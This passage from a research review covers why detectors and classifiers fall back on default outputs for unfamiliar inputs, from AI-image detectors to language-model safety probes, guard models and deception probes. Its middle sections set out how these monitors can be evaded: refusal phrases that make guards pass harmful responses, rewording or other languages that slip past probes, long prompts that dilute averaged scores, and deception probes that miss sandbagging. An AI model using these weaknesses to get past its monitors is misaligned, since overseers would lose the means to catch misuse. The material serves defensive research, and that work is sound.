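where the features hᵢ are never negative. Features with positive weights therefore count as evidence of fakery, and those with negative weights as evidence that the picture is real. The second kind causes trouble when better generators reproduce the same features. It also hides partial edits. If the repainted part of a photograph adds 4 to the score, the untouched part subtracts 5 and b is 0, the probability of "fake" is only 0.27.

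Rajan and Lee retrain just the last layer of the network, setting any weight that becomes negative to zero after each step. Only b can then move a score towards "real", so b must be negative for the detector to classify any photograph as real. With b at −2, the edited photograph scores 4 − 2 = 2, which gives it a 0.88 probability of being fake. A picture without any evidence of fakery scores b alone, as in a fallback, but here that score means "real" even when the classes are balanced.

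They applied this to a detector trained on latent diffusion fakes. Its average precision, which is 100% when every fake ranks above every real picture, rose from 57.3% to 99.3% on FLUX, a newer generator of the same family. On photographs with about half their pixels repainted by AI, it rose from 6.1% to 97.5%; a random ranking would score 5%. Accuracy at a fixed threshold, which average precision does not measure, also rose, from 80.9% to 99.0% on the generator VQDM.

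The method is meant for a known family of generators, and a fake from another family may contain none of the evidence it relies on. That evidence can also be misleading. The retrained detector still gave enlarged photographs higher "fake" scores, and the accuracy of a version trained on ProGAN fell from almost 100% to 87% on two test sets whose "real" pictures are video-game scenes. Earlier layers can also turn the absence of a feature associated with real pictures, such as WebP compression, into apparent evidence of fakery.

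### A boundary around real pictures

Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *SimLBR*, chose the opposite default. They argue that photographs change slowly while generators change constantly, so the boundary should enclose the photographs and "fake" should be the leftover class. Their detector is a small network on top of frozen features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. For its "fake" examples, they blend the features of a photograph and a fake:

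L = αL_real + (1 − α)L_fake

with α chosen at random between 0.5 and 0.8. Every blend is at least half photograph, yet its label is "fake". If photographs had a grid strength of 0 and fakes 1, the blends would lie between 0.2 and 0.5, so the boundary would have to move from about 0.5 to below 0.2. A new generator's fake with a grid strength of 0.3 would then count as fake. One with no grid at all would still pass, so the method needs features in which unfamiliar fakes differ at least slightly from photographs. With features from the older DINOv2, blending did not improve average accuracy.

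The table shows results on Chameleon, a test set whose fakes people had mistaken for real pictures. Each cell gives the share of fakes detected, then the share of real pictures recognised as real.

| Detector | Trained on ProGAN | Trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP features | 3% / 98% | 75% / 41% |
| DINOv3 without blending | 7% / 99% | 89% / 87% |
| DINOv3 with blending (SimLBR) | 76% / 91% | 93% / 80% |

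For detectors trained on ProGAN's fakes, blending largely removed the default answer of "real". The DINOv3 detector trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, already caught most fakes without blending, and blending lowered its overall accuracy from 87.8% to 85.6%. The choice of training fakes therefore mattered about as much as the blending.

In the CLIP row, the version trained on Stable Diffusion labelled 59% of the real pictures as fake, so "real" is not always the default label. *SSAFE* (2026) trained its detector on four different training sets, and the share of modern photographs it correctly labelled as real ranged from 29.7% to 98.3%. The training set with the lowest share contained fakes from 35 generation methods. *Community Forensics* (2025), which used 4,803 generators, found that detection improves as the number of generators in training grows, but the SSAFE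 result suggests that variety among the fakes does not alone prevent a detector from labelling real photographs as fake.

### Missed fakes and false accusations

The number of errors each default causes depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a website receives 10,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, and the Chameleon rates apply. If both detectors are trained on ProGAN, the one without blending would catch 7 fakes and wrongly flag 96 real pictures, while SimLBR would catch 76 fakes and wrongly flag 917 real pictures, or about 12 extra false alarms for each extra fake caught. If both are trained on Stable Diffusion, SimLBR would catch 4 more fakes than the detector without blending and wrongly flag 673 more real pictures, or about 170 for each extra fake. Chameleon's fakes are unusually convincing, so these figures do not describe an ordinary website.

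A developer can instead first choose what share of real pictures the detector may wrongly flag as fake. *Déjà VAE* (2026) describes setting the threshold from real pictures alone, so that only 5% or 1% of them exceed it, and then measuring how many fakes the detector still catches. The chosen rate holds only for pictures like those used to set the threshold, and compression or blurring can change it. Even at 1%, the website would wrongly flag about 99 of its 9,900 real pictures, nearly as many as there are fakes.

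## Tests of text safety classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

Companies that run language models use classifiers to catch requests for help with crimes, weapons or cyberattacks. These classifiers are trained on a limited set of harmful examples and later receive new kinds, so, like detectors of AI-made pictures, they can default to one label for all unfamiliar inputs.

Two designs of text safety classifier are common. A guard model is a language model trained to label a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless. A probe uses the activations x that the model answering the user already computes. In the simplest version, its score is w·x + b, and a positive score means "harmful". A probe therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of the service, while checking every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double it.

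A prompt can be unfamiliar because it comes from a different dataset than the training prompts, or because of its phrasing, language or length. It still has a correct label, unlike a black frame.

### Harmful prompts from another dataset

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that puts the widest possible margin between two classes. It classified prompts as harmful or harmless from the model's last-layer activations at the end of the prompt. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes were right at least 98.8% of the time.

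On other datasets, the classifiers correctly labeled only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench, but 79.2% to 95.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

Each of these test sets contains only one class, so accuracy is the share of prompts given the correct label. An accuracy of 0% on HarmBench means the probe labeled every harmful prompt as harmless. A program that always output "harmless" would score 0% on HarmBench and AdvBench and 100% on Dolly.

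Two further experiments help explain the errors. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained probes on harmful datasets such as HarmBench and tested them on "cleaned" versions of the same prompts. A language model had replaced the harmful content with harmless words but kept the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In the second, the language model also reworded the cleaned prompts. The table converts all the results to the percentage of prompts labelled harmful. In every row, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca.

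| Harmful training prompts | Test prompts | Correct label | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | HarmBench | Harmful | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | AdvBench | Harmful | 11.9 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Dolly | Harmless | 9.4 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| HarmBench | HarmBench, cleaned | Harmless | 75.5 | 79.0 | 63.5 |
| HarmBench | HarmBench, cleaned and reworded | Harmless | 9.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

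### Class balance, a leftover class or the format

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. They did not try to separate the possible causes of a default output, so the following comparison is an inference from their figures.

The researchers used at most 500 prompts from each dataset to keep the classes more even, but a small remaining imbalance could still matter because it can change a support vector machine's best constant score. The loss is max(0, 1 − ys), where s is the score and y is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. With equal classes, every constant score from −1 to 1 gives the same average loss. With 500 harmless and 400 harmful prompts, the best constant score is −1, a clear "harmless".

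However, a fallback of this kind should treat all unfamiliar prompts alike. In six of the seven models, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. For Gemma-3-27B, it flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts and 0% of the HarmBench prompts. The prompts therefore did affect the scores, but in the wrong direction. Lowering the threshold to catch HarmBench prompts would also flag even more of Dolly's harmless ones.

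A leftover class fits the first three rows better, with "harmless" as the answer for anything unlike the harmful training prompts. But across four datasets and three models, the probes labelled 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe wrongly flagged 79% of the cleaned HarmBench prompts, while one trained on another dataset flagged only 7.5% of the harmful originals. The labels depended more on which datasets the probe was trained on than on whether the prompt was harmful.

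The format of the prompts could produce this pattern. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca contains many commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe that associated questions with harm and commands with safety would miss harmful commands in AdvBench and flag some ordinary questions in Dolly. Nobody has tested whether these probes use this rule.

Rewording the cleaned prompts raised the share labelled harmless to between 82.7% and 100%, which supports an explanation based on format. This support is limited because all the reworded prompts were harmless, so a probe that labelled every unfamiliar phrasing harmless would have scored 100%. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would distinguish between the two explanations.

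Trigger words also affect the probes, which gave false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". But trigger words alone cannot easily explain why the probes missed prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, since harmful requests usually contain alarming words too.

A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was also 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets. Vocabulary is therefore enough to separate those datasets, though this doesn't prove that the probes used it. But even probes on the first layer, where the model has combined little of the context, were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar prompts and failed on AdvBench much as the other probes did.

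When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models themselves whether prompts were harmful, the models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of those in HarmBench and AdvBench correctly. Both datasets are public, so the models may have met some of the prompts in training, but the gap between their accuracy and the probes' is large enough to suggest that the probes used the wrong part of the available information. Models trained to refuse harmful requests can have similar weaknesses. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that such models' refusals depended partly on the prompt template and on alarming words.

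### When the dataset gives away the label

More varied training data should make such shortcuts less reliable. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email.

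The usual test holds out some prompts from every dataset. Fomin compared it with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a probe on all datasets but one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 means a perfect ranking, fell from 0.996 on the usual test to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

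Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. Such features are easy to find, since a classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset from the model's activations was right 89% of the time. Mixed datasets had the same problem. In one with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, the probe's accuracy was 94.5% when it had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not.

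At the default threshold, the Llama probe correctly classified an average of 73% of the prompts in the six malicious datasets and 94% of those in the five harmless ones. Training weighted both classes equally, so label frequencies cannot explain this bias towards "harmless". HarmBench was again the hardest dataset, but the probe detected 42.8% of its prompts, more than any probe that Wang and colleagues had trained on a single harmful dataset. Broader training data may have helped, although the two studies differ in other ways.

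The default also depends on the underlying model. On a dataset of injections aimed at AI agents, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B but 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

### How many features are shortcuts

To look for shortcuts inside the probe, Fomin split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, as Aparin and colleagues did for Whisper. The retention of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

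where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing from training. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 1.8 without one dataset and to 0.06 without another, the retention is 0.03, and the feature is useful mainly because of that second dataset.

At a cutoff of 0.5, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B depended on a particular dataset, compared with 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure is 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7, so the exact share is not very informative. Low retention can also have a harmless cause, since removing a dataset may shift weight between two features that carry the same information.

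These features also do not explain the poor results by themselves. Removing all 14 of Llama's dataset-dependent features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took over their role. Fomin does not claim that the dataset-dependent features cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies, including class balancing, giving some prompts more weight and training the probe against a classifier that identifies datasets, changed overall results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The most harmful remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. It raised accuracy on one dataset of injections by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34. Those directions evidently also carried information about a prompt's danger, so removing the shortcut removed some of that information too.

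### Probes and guard models on the same attacks

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with two guard models from Meta and with Llama-3.1-8B itself, asked directly. Fomin tested the probe only on datasets that were not in its training data, using a cautious threshold of 0.9. The figures are the percentage of prompts flagged.

| Prompts | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Llama asked directly | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
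| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Injections hidden in documents | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 53.1 |
| Injections aimed at an agent's tools | – | – | 21.5 | 91.5 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

LlamaGuard was best on plain harmful requests, which it was built for, and missed most of the others. The probe caught far more injections at a similar false-alarm rate. The two guard models have no result for attacks on an agent's tools because their input format cannot represent tools.

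Asking a model directly whether a prompt contains an injection is not a reliable alternative. Across four wordings of the question, Llama caught between 11% and 93% of the hidden injections, and the wording that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

Two smaller text classifiers had opposite defaults, although both started from the same pretrained network and were trained on prompt injections. ProtectAI's classifier flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts, but it also flagged only 8% of hidden injections and none of the plain harmful requests. Deepset's flagged 99.8% of attacks and 82.4% of harmless prompts. The two hypothetical picture detectors differed in the same way, with one labelling unfamiliar pictures "real" and the other labelling them "fake". Without the classifiers' scores, we cannot tell whether their features differ or only their thresholds.

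### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

Guard models that check responses can learn a different shortcut, treating refusal as a sign that a response is harmless. Developers often collect harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without it, so almost all refusals in the training data are labeled "harmless". Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two widely used training sets. In one, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "harmless". In the other, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) were labeled "harmful".

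A response can contain a refusal phrase and still include harmful content. The first training set has no such response, just as the owl detector's training set had no owl photographed by day. A guard can therefore reduce its training loss by treating refusal wording as evidence of safety.

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families and found that refusal wording could make them label harmful responses harmless. The guards trained on the two audited sets were the most affected overall. Neutral text had much less effect on these guards, so the errors were not simply due to the response having changed. Refusal wording also affected some guards with undisclosed training data. In three families with two sizes, the smaller guard was generally more vulnerable.

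Two guards were trained on more varied safe responses, which also included explanations of risk and offers of other help. On one of the two main tests, refusal wording affected them little more than neutral text did. These guards differ from the others in more than their training data, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

The researchers found a small share of each guard's internal components that contributed to the shortcut and switched them off, without retraining the rest. Failures fell by about 79% on average, while accuracy on ordinary responses and recognition of genuine refusals changed little. The shortcut was thus easier to separate from the legitimate feature here than in the probes that Fomin studied.

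### Probes that use more than keywords

The strongest evidence for probes comes from prompts whose vocabulary does not reveal the label. The XSTest dataset pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones that contain the same alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for four models on most types of XSTest prompt and tested them on the remaining types. The probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73.

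The advantage was smaller on prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. They flagged only 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The probes had therefore learned something beyond keywords, but whether a prompt sounded harmful still affected their scores.

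Thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. Accuracy can therefore collapse partly because scores shift together, even when the probe still ranks many harmful prompts above harmless ones.

Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two later models developed from the one it was trained on. In these models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°. If scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and rotation is the only change, a rotation of θ multiplies the separation between the classes by cos θ. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of the separation, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The measured changes in AUC on XSTest were smaller, from −0.011 to +0.027, probably because some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights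 and so did not affect its scores.

Models classify prompts well when asked, so another approach is to ask them before reading the probe. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message that told the model to sort the input into one of two classes. In leave-one-dataset-out tests on three models, the instruction raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points, with most of the gain where the probe had done badly without it.

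For two of the models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking as much as "malicious" and "benign" did. The third model was already close to the maximum and gained little. The wording still mattered, however. On one dataset, a neutral instruction to read the message carefully lowered the Llama probe's AUC from 83 to 63 points.

### Deception probes

Other probes are meant to detect deception by a model. In the usual training method, the model repeats true statements under instructions to act as either an honest or a deceptive person, and the probe is trained to tell which instruction the model received.

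Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such a probe on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses and found an average AUC of 0.689. On one dataset, in which a model is pressured to contradict facts it has learned, the AUC was 0.374, so the probe usually scored honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained features that separated the classes in those nine datasets, though these could include shortcuts specific to a single dataset.

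The instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the differences in performance between 2,000 probes, far more than the layer or the choice of facts. The average AUC was 0.797 when the researchers chose the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe chosen in advance. Earlier deception probes had also given false alarms on fiction and role-play, which suggests that they partly detected made-up content of any kind.

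In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated why deception probes fail on new datasets. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other kinds of deception, where its AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.87. Probes trained on the test data reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, so those directions did contain the useful information.

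A search that used labels from the test data found 8 to 15 directions on which a probe trained only on role-play did nearly as well. Choosing the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily brought no such improvement. These heavily weighted directions appeared to represent surface features of the role-play scenarios, while the ones that transferred appeared to represent the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly.

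Without test labels, the right directions are harder to find. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each direction and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. On a dataset about concealed insider trading, a probe restricted to the approved directions closed 78% of the gap to the search that used test labels, but on one about deliberate underperformance it closed only 25%.

### Other languages

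Translation changes nearly every surface feature of a prompt but is meant to preserve its meaning. Guard models now have reported coverage of up to 119 languages, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), but much of their non-English training data is machine-translated from English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes performance drops outside English to decision boundaries that training never exercised in those languages.

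In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), two safety classifiers labelled models' responses to 50 harmful prompts in each of four languages. Their labels matched human labels for 100% and 88% of the Korean responses, but only 70% and 64% of the Swahili ones. With 50 prompts, a measured 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%. The annotators worked from Korean translations, so translation errors may also have lowered agreement. The agreement rates do not show which label the classifiers tended to assign.

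*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) shows the direction of the errors more clearly by comparing guards for AI agents in several languages. One guard with 9 billion parameters caught 3.8 percentage points fewer attacks in other languages with plentiful training data, and 5.5 points fewer in Swahili and Amharic, which have little. Two guards with 4 billion parameters instead blocked more often in Swahili and Amharic. One of these small guards changed 11.1% of its verdicts in Amharic, the largest share in the comparison, while two larger models hardly changed in any language. The guards therefore have no common default label for unfamiliar languages, and an average over several guards can hide opposite errors.

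Guards often perform best in English. Every model family that *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested on a benchmark for African languages scored highest in English. Models' own refusals follow this pattern less consistently. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

### Long prompts and probes in production

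A probe that scores every token has to combine the scores into one, and how it does so can create a default output for long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, and ordinary tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +2, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmful. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

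Taking the highest score instead creates the opposite problem. If each harmless token has a chance p of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1 in a million, this is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in Google's probes for detecting requests related to cyberattacks. They built the long prompts by combining requests with large collections of code. The probes in every row but the last were trained only on short prompts. The figures are percentages.

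| How the probe combines tokens | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

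The first three probes perform similarly on short prompts but have opposite defaults on long ones. The probes' arithmetic alone can produce this difference, without any effect from class balance or a shortcut in the training data. The fourth design largely solves the problem. Training on long prompts does too, but it takes 22 times the training resources.

Unusual phrasing remained difficult. The fourth probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, missed 42.5% of harmful requests rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given the same task, missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues obtained lower overall error by using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to the language model, though the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

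Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a more recent probe directly on long conversations, using more than a million labelled passages from sessions with AI agents. The probe updates a running memory at each token, so its score reflects earlier messages without averaging over all of them. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

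The sessions in this test came from the same sources as the training data, and Fomin found that such tests overstate performance. On outside data with the same thresholds, the probe caught 78.7% of isolated harmful requests. It flagged 5.7% of harmless questions about security but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, a tenfold difference in the false alarm rate. When few false alarms were allowed, language models that read the text did better than the probe on the isolated requests. Both the probe and the language models became less accurate later in long sessions, though the probe remained more accurate than the language models.

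### Empty prompts

The experiments above all used prompts or responses with content, and no one appears to have published a test of what a safety probe or guard model outputs for an empty prompt. The closest measurement comes from Tsatsos, whose probes flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. Zhao and colleagues ran their "N/A" test on a general language model, not a trained safety classifier.

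A probe would receive nonzero input even from an empty prompt, because most chat systems wrap each message in a template whose tokens produce activations. Many probes also subtract the average training activation from their input, so the score equals the constant b when the prompt's activations match that average, rather than when the prompt is empty. A blank message could therefore receive either label, and neither b nor the label frequencies in the training set would be enough to predict which.

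## Experiments that change the default output

Different causes can give a detector the same default output, so observing that output is often not enough to identify the cause. A safety classifier that passes every blank message may be falling back on the label frequencies in its training data, or it may have learned that short messages are usually harmless. An experimenter can test each explanation by predicting how a change to the training data will affect the output, then making the change. If the classifier falls back on label frequencies, raising the share of harmful prompts in training should raise its harm probability for blank messages of every length. If it relies on shortness, making short prompts harmful as often as long ones should change its output mainly for short blank messages.

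Experimenters should predict where the default output will move, because almost any retraining changes it slightly. Some experiments have changed the training inputs, by retraining a ResNet on masked pictures or adding silent recordings to Whisper's training data. Others have changed the loss, the labels of unfamiliar examples, or the rule that turns scores into an answer.

### A loss that favours abstaining

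Kang and colleagues built a classifier that can name a class or abstain. The reward is +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. The network estimates the reward for each action, and the software chooses the action with the highest estimate.

Training uses the squared error, so the best constant estimate for each action is its average reward. With ten equally common classes, naming any particular class is right a tenth of the time and earns on average

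0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0, so a network that falls back on the constant estimates abstains. An ordinary cross-entropy classifier instead learns to output the best action for each picture. For a training picture, that action is always the true class, so the classifier's constant answer gives abstaining a probability of zero.

When the researchers added more and more noise to CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, the estimates moved towards −3.5 for the classes and 0 for abstaining, as predicted. They also compared the two classifiers on pictures of furniture in unfamiliar styles and on two datasets with unfamiliar subtypes of animals or objects in the test pictures. On all four datasets, the reward-predicting network abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar, while the ordinary classifier almost never did. The two earned similar rewards on familiar pictures,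 but the reward-predicting network did increasingly better on unfamiliar ones.

This comparison favours the reward-predicting network, because a developer would normally let an ordinary classifier abstain when its confidence is low. Under these rewards, naming a class with a probability p of being right earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p exceeds 0.8. Kang and colleagues tested a confidence threshold only on a version of the classifier whose confidence had first been adjusted using the unfamiliar pictures themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the loss can determine the default, but not that predicting rewards works better than a threshold. Kang and colleagues note that other methods would probably do better.

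The same rewards could produce a worse default in a safety classifier with unequal classes. If 10% of the training prompts are harmful, always answering "harmless" earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. This is more than abstaining earns, so the fallback would pass every prompt. Changing the reward for a missed harmful prompt from −4 to −20 lowers that average to −1.1 and makes abstaining the fallback. But it also affects familiar prompts, which the classifier would pass only if the probability of harm was below about 5%, compared with 20% before.

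### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Three of the same researchers applied this idea to a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A language model already knows many facts before finetuning, so some finetuning questions are familiar to it and others are not. The paper's hypothesis is that the model learns a "blind guess" for the unfamiliar ones:

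P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here sᵢ is the target answer or the reward function for example i. The formula gives the optimal constant solution, restricted to the examples that the model could not answer before finetuning.

In the first test, the researchers finetuned two models on multiple-choice questions. In both training sets, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first model's training set, but were half B and half C in the second's. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of answers to the unfamiliar questions in its training set. The second model's predictions therefore did not follow the label frequencies of its whole training set, where A and D were still common among the familiar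 questions.

In a second test, with trivia questions, the researchers changed the target answer to "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions. The model then gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. A control model learned from the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned regardless of familiarity. It did not give that answer more often as questions became less familiar, so the number of such answers in training cannot explain the result.

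The default output also changed with the rewards used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. A right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so guessing among four options scored −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, models guessed when abstaining scored −3 and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

The closest case to a safety classifier is a reward model that judges whether an answer is correct. Half of the familiar training answers were correct. The reward model's output for unfamiliar answers moved towards "correct" when all the unfamiliar training answers were correct, and towards "wrong" when they were all wrong. A guard model might likewise default to whichever label its unfamiliar training prompts carry, but the experiments did not include one.

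The researchers used this result to reduce false statements in longer texts. They trained a cautious reward model on graded answers from Llama 2, which tend to be wrong where the model lacks knowledge. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of true facts to 64% in biographies and 80% in plot summaries. With a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, the shares were 53% and 54%.

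Later work found that finetuning on unfamiliar examples can also make a model less accurate on familiar questions. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, finetuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

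One possible explanation is that such training teaches a model to guess when it lacks the answer. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Both kinds gave the model the same practice in answering questions about unfamiliar things. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on facts the model had already learned by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4 points. Learning to guess therefore cannot explain most of the loss. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model gave wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. An invented answer is therefore not always a default, though this result is consistent with the blind-guess hypothesis, which concerns questions that the model could not answer in the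 first place.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a change that looks more like a fallback. They trained a model on invented biographies in which every fact of one type, such as people's university subjects, was new to it. Accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The model also attended less to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. An answer that hardly depends on the name will tend to be the same for many people. Adding a few known facts late in training restored the attention to names and substantially reduced the errors.

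### Background classes and outlier training

A developer can also train a detector on examples of "nothing", for instance by giving them an extra label called a background class. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a digit classifier with handwritten letters as the background class, then tested it on characters from Devanagari, an Indian script. Most of these fell into the background class, although the training data contained none. But many overlapped with the digits, and the network gave some a high probability of being a particular digit.

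Another method keeps the original labels and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them when it receives an outlier, an example from outside the known classes. For C classes, the loss on an outlier is the one that Ditria and Drummond used for unmarked pictures in their watermark decoder:

−(1/C) Σ ln q_c

where q_c is the probability of class c. With ten classes, the loss is 2.30 if each has a probability of 0.1, and 4.15 if one has 0.91 and the others 0.01 each.

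Dhamija and colleagues noticed that even in an ordinary network, unfamiliar characters often produced shorter feature vectors than digits did. They therefore added a second loss that pushes the feature vectors of outliers towards zero and those of known classes above a minimum length. If the last layer has no bias terms, a feature vector of zero gives every class the same probability. The second loss strengthens the same shrinking that Kang and colleagues later proposed as the reason ordinary networks fall back to a default output.

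*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) applied this kind of training more widely. Its objective, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives it, is the average of

L(f(x), y) + λ L_OE(f(x′))

where x is an ordinary example with label y, x′ is an outlier, and λ sets how much the outliers count. For a classifier, L_OE can be the loss above. In a safety classifier with two labels, it pushes the harm probability of outliers towards 0.5, the usual threshold, so the operator would need a separate rule for probabilities near the middle.

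*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reports that the benefit extends to kinds of input that the developer did not include, based on tests with outliers from different datasets. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, treats an explicit extra class as only a rough upper bound on performance, because the method assumes that developers know and can label the unfamiliar pictures in advance.

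Even a large set of outliers leaves many errors. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as known classes and 800 others as outliers. On images from other datasets, ordinary outlier exposure reached an area under the curve of 85.8%. The paper compared only two versions of outlier exposure, so this comparison does not show how much the outliers helped.

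Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither method solves the underlying problem. A network trained to separate cats from dogs does not need to learn the features that distinguish either from an aeroplane, and training it on a limited set of outliers teaches it only some of them.

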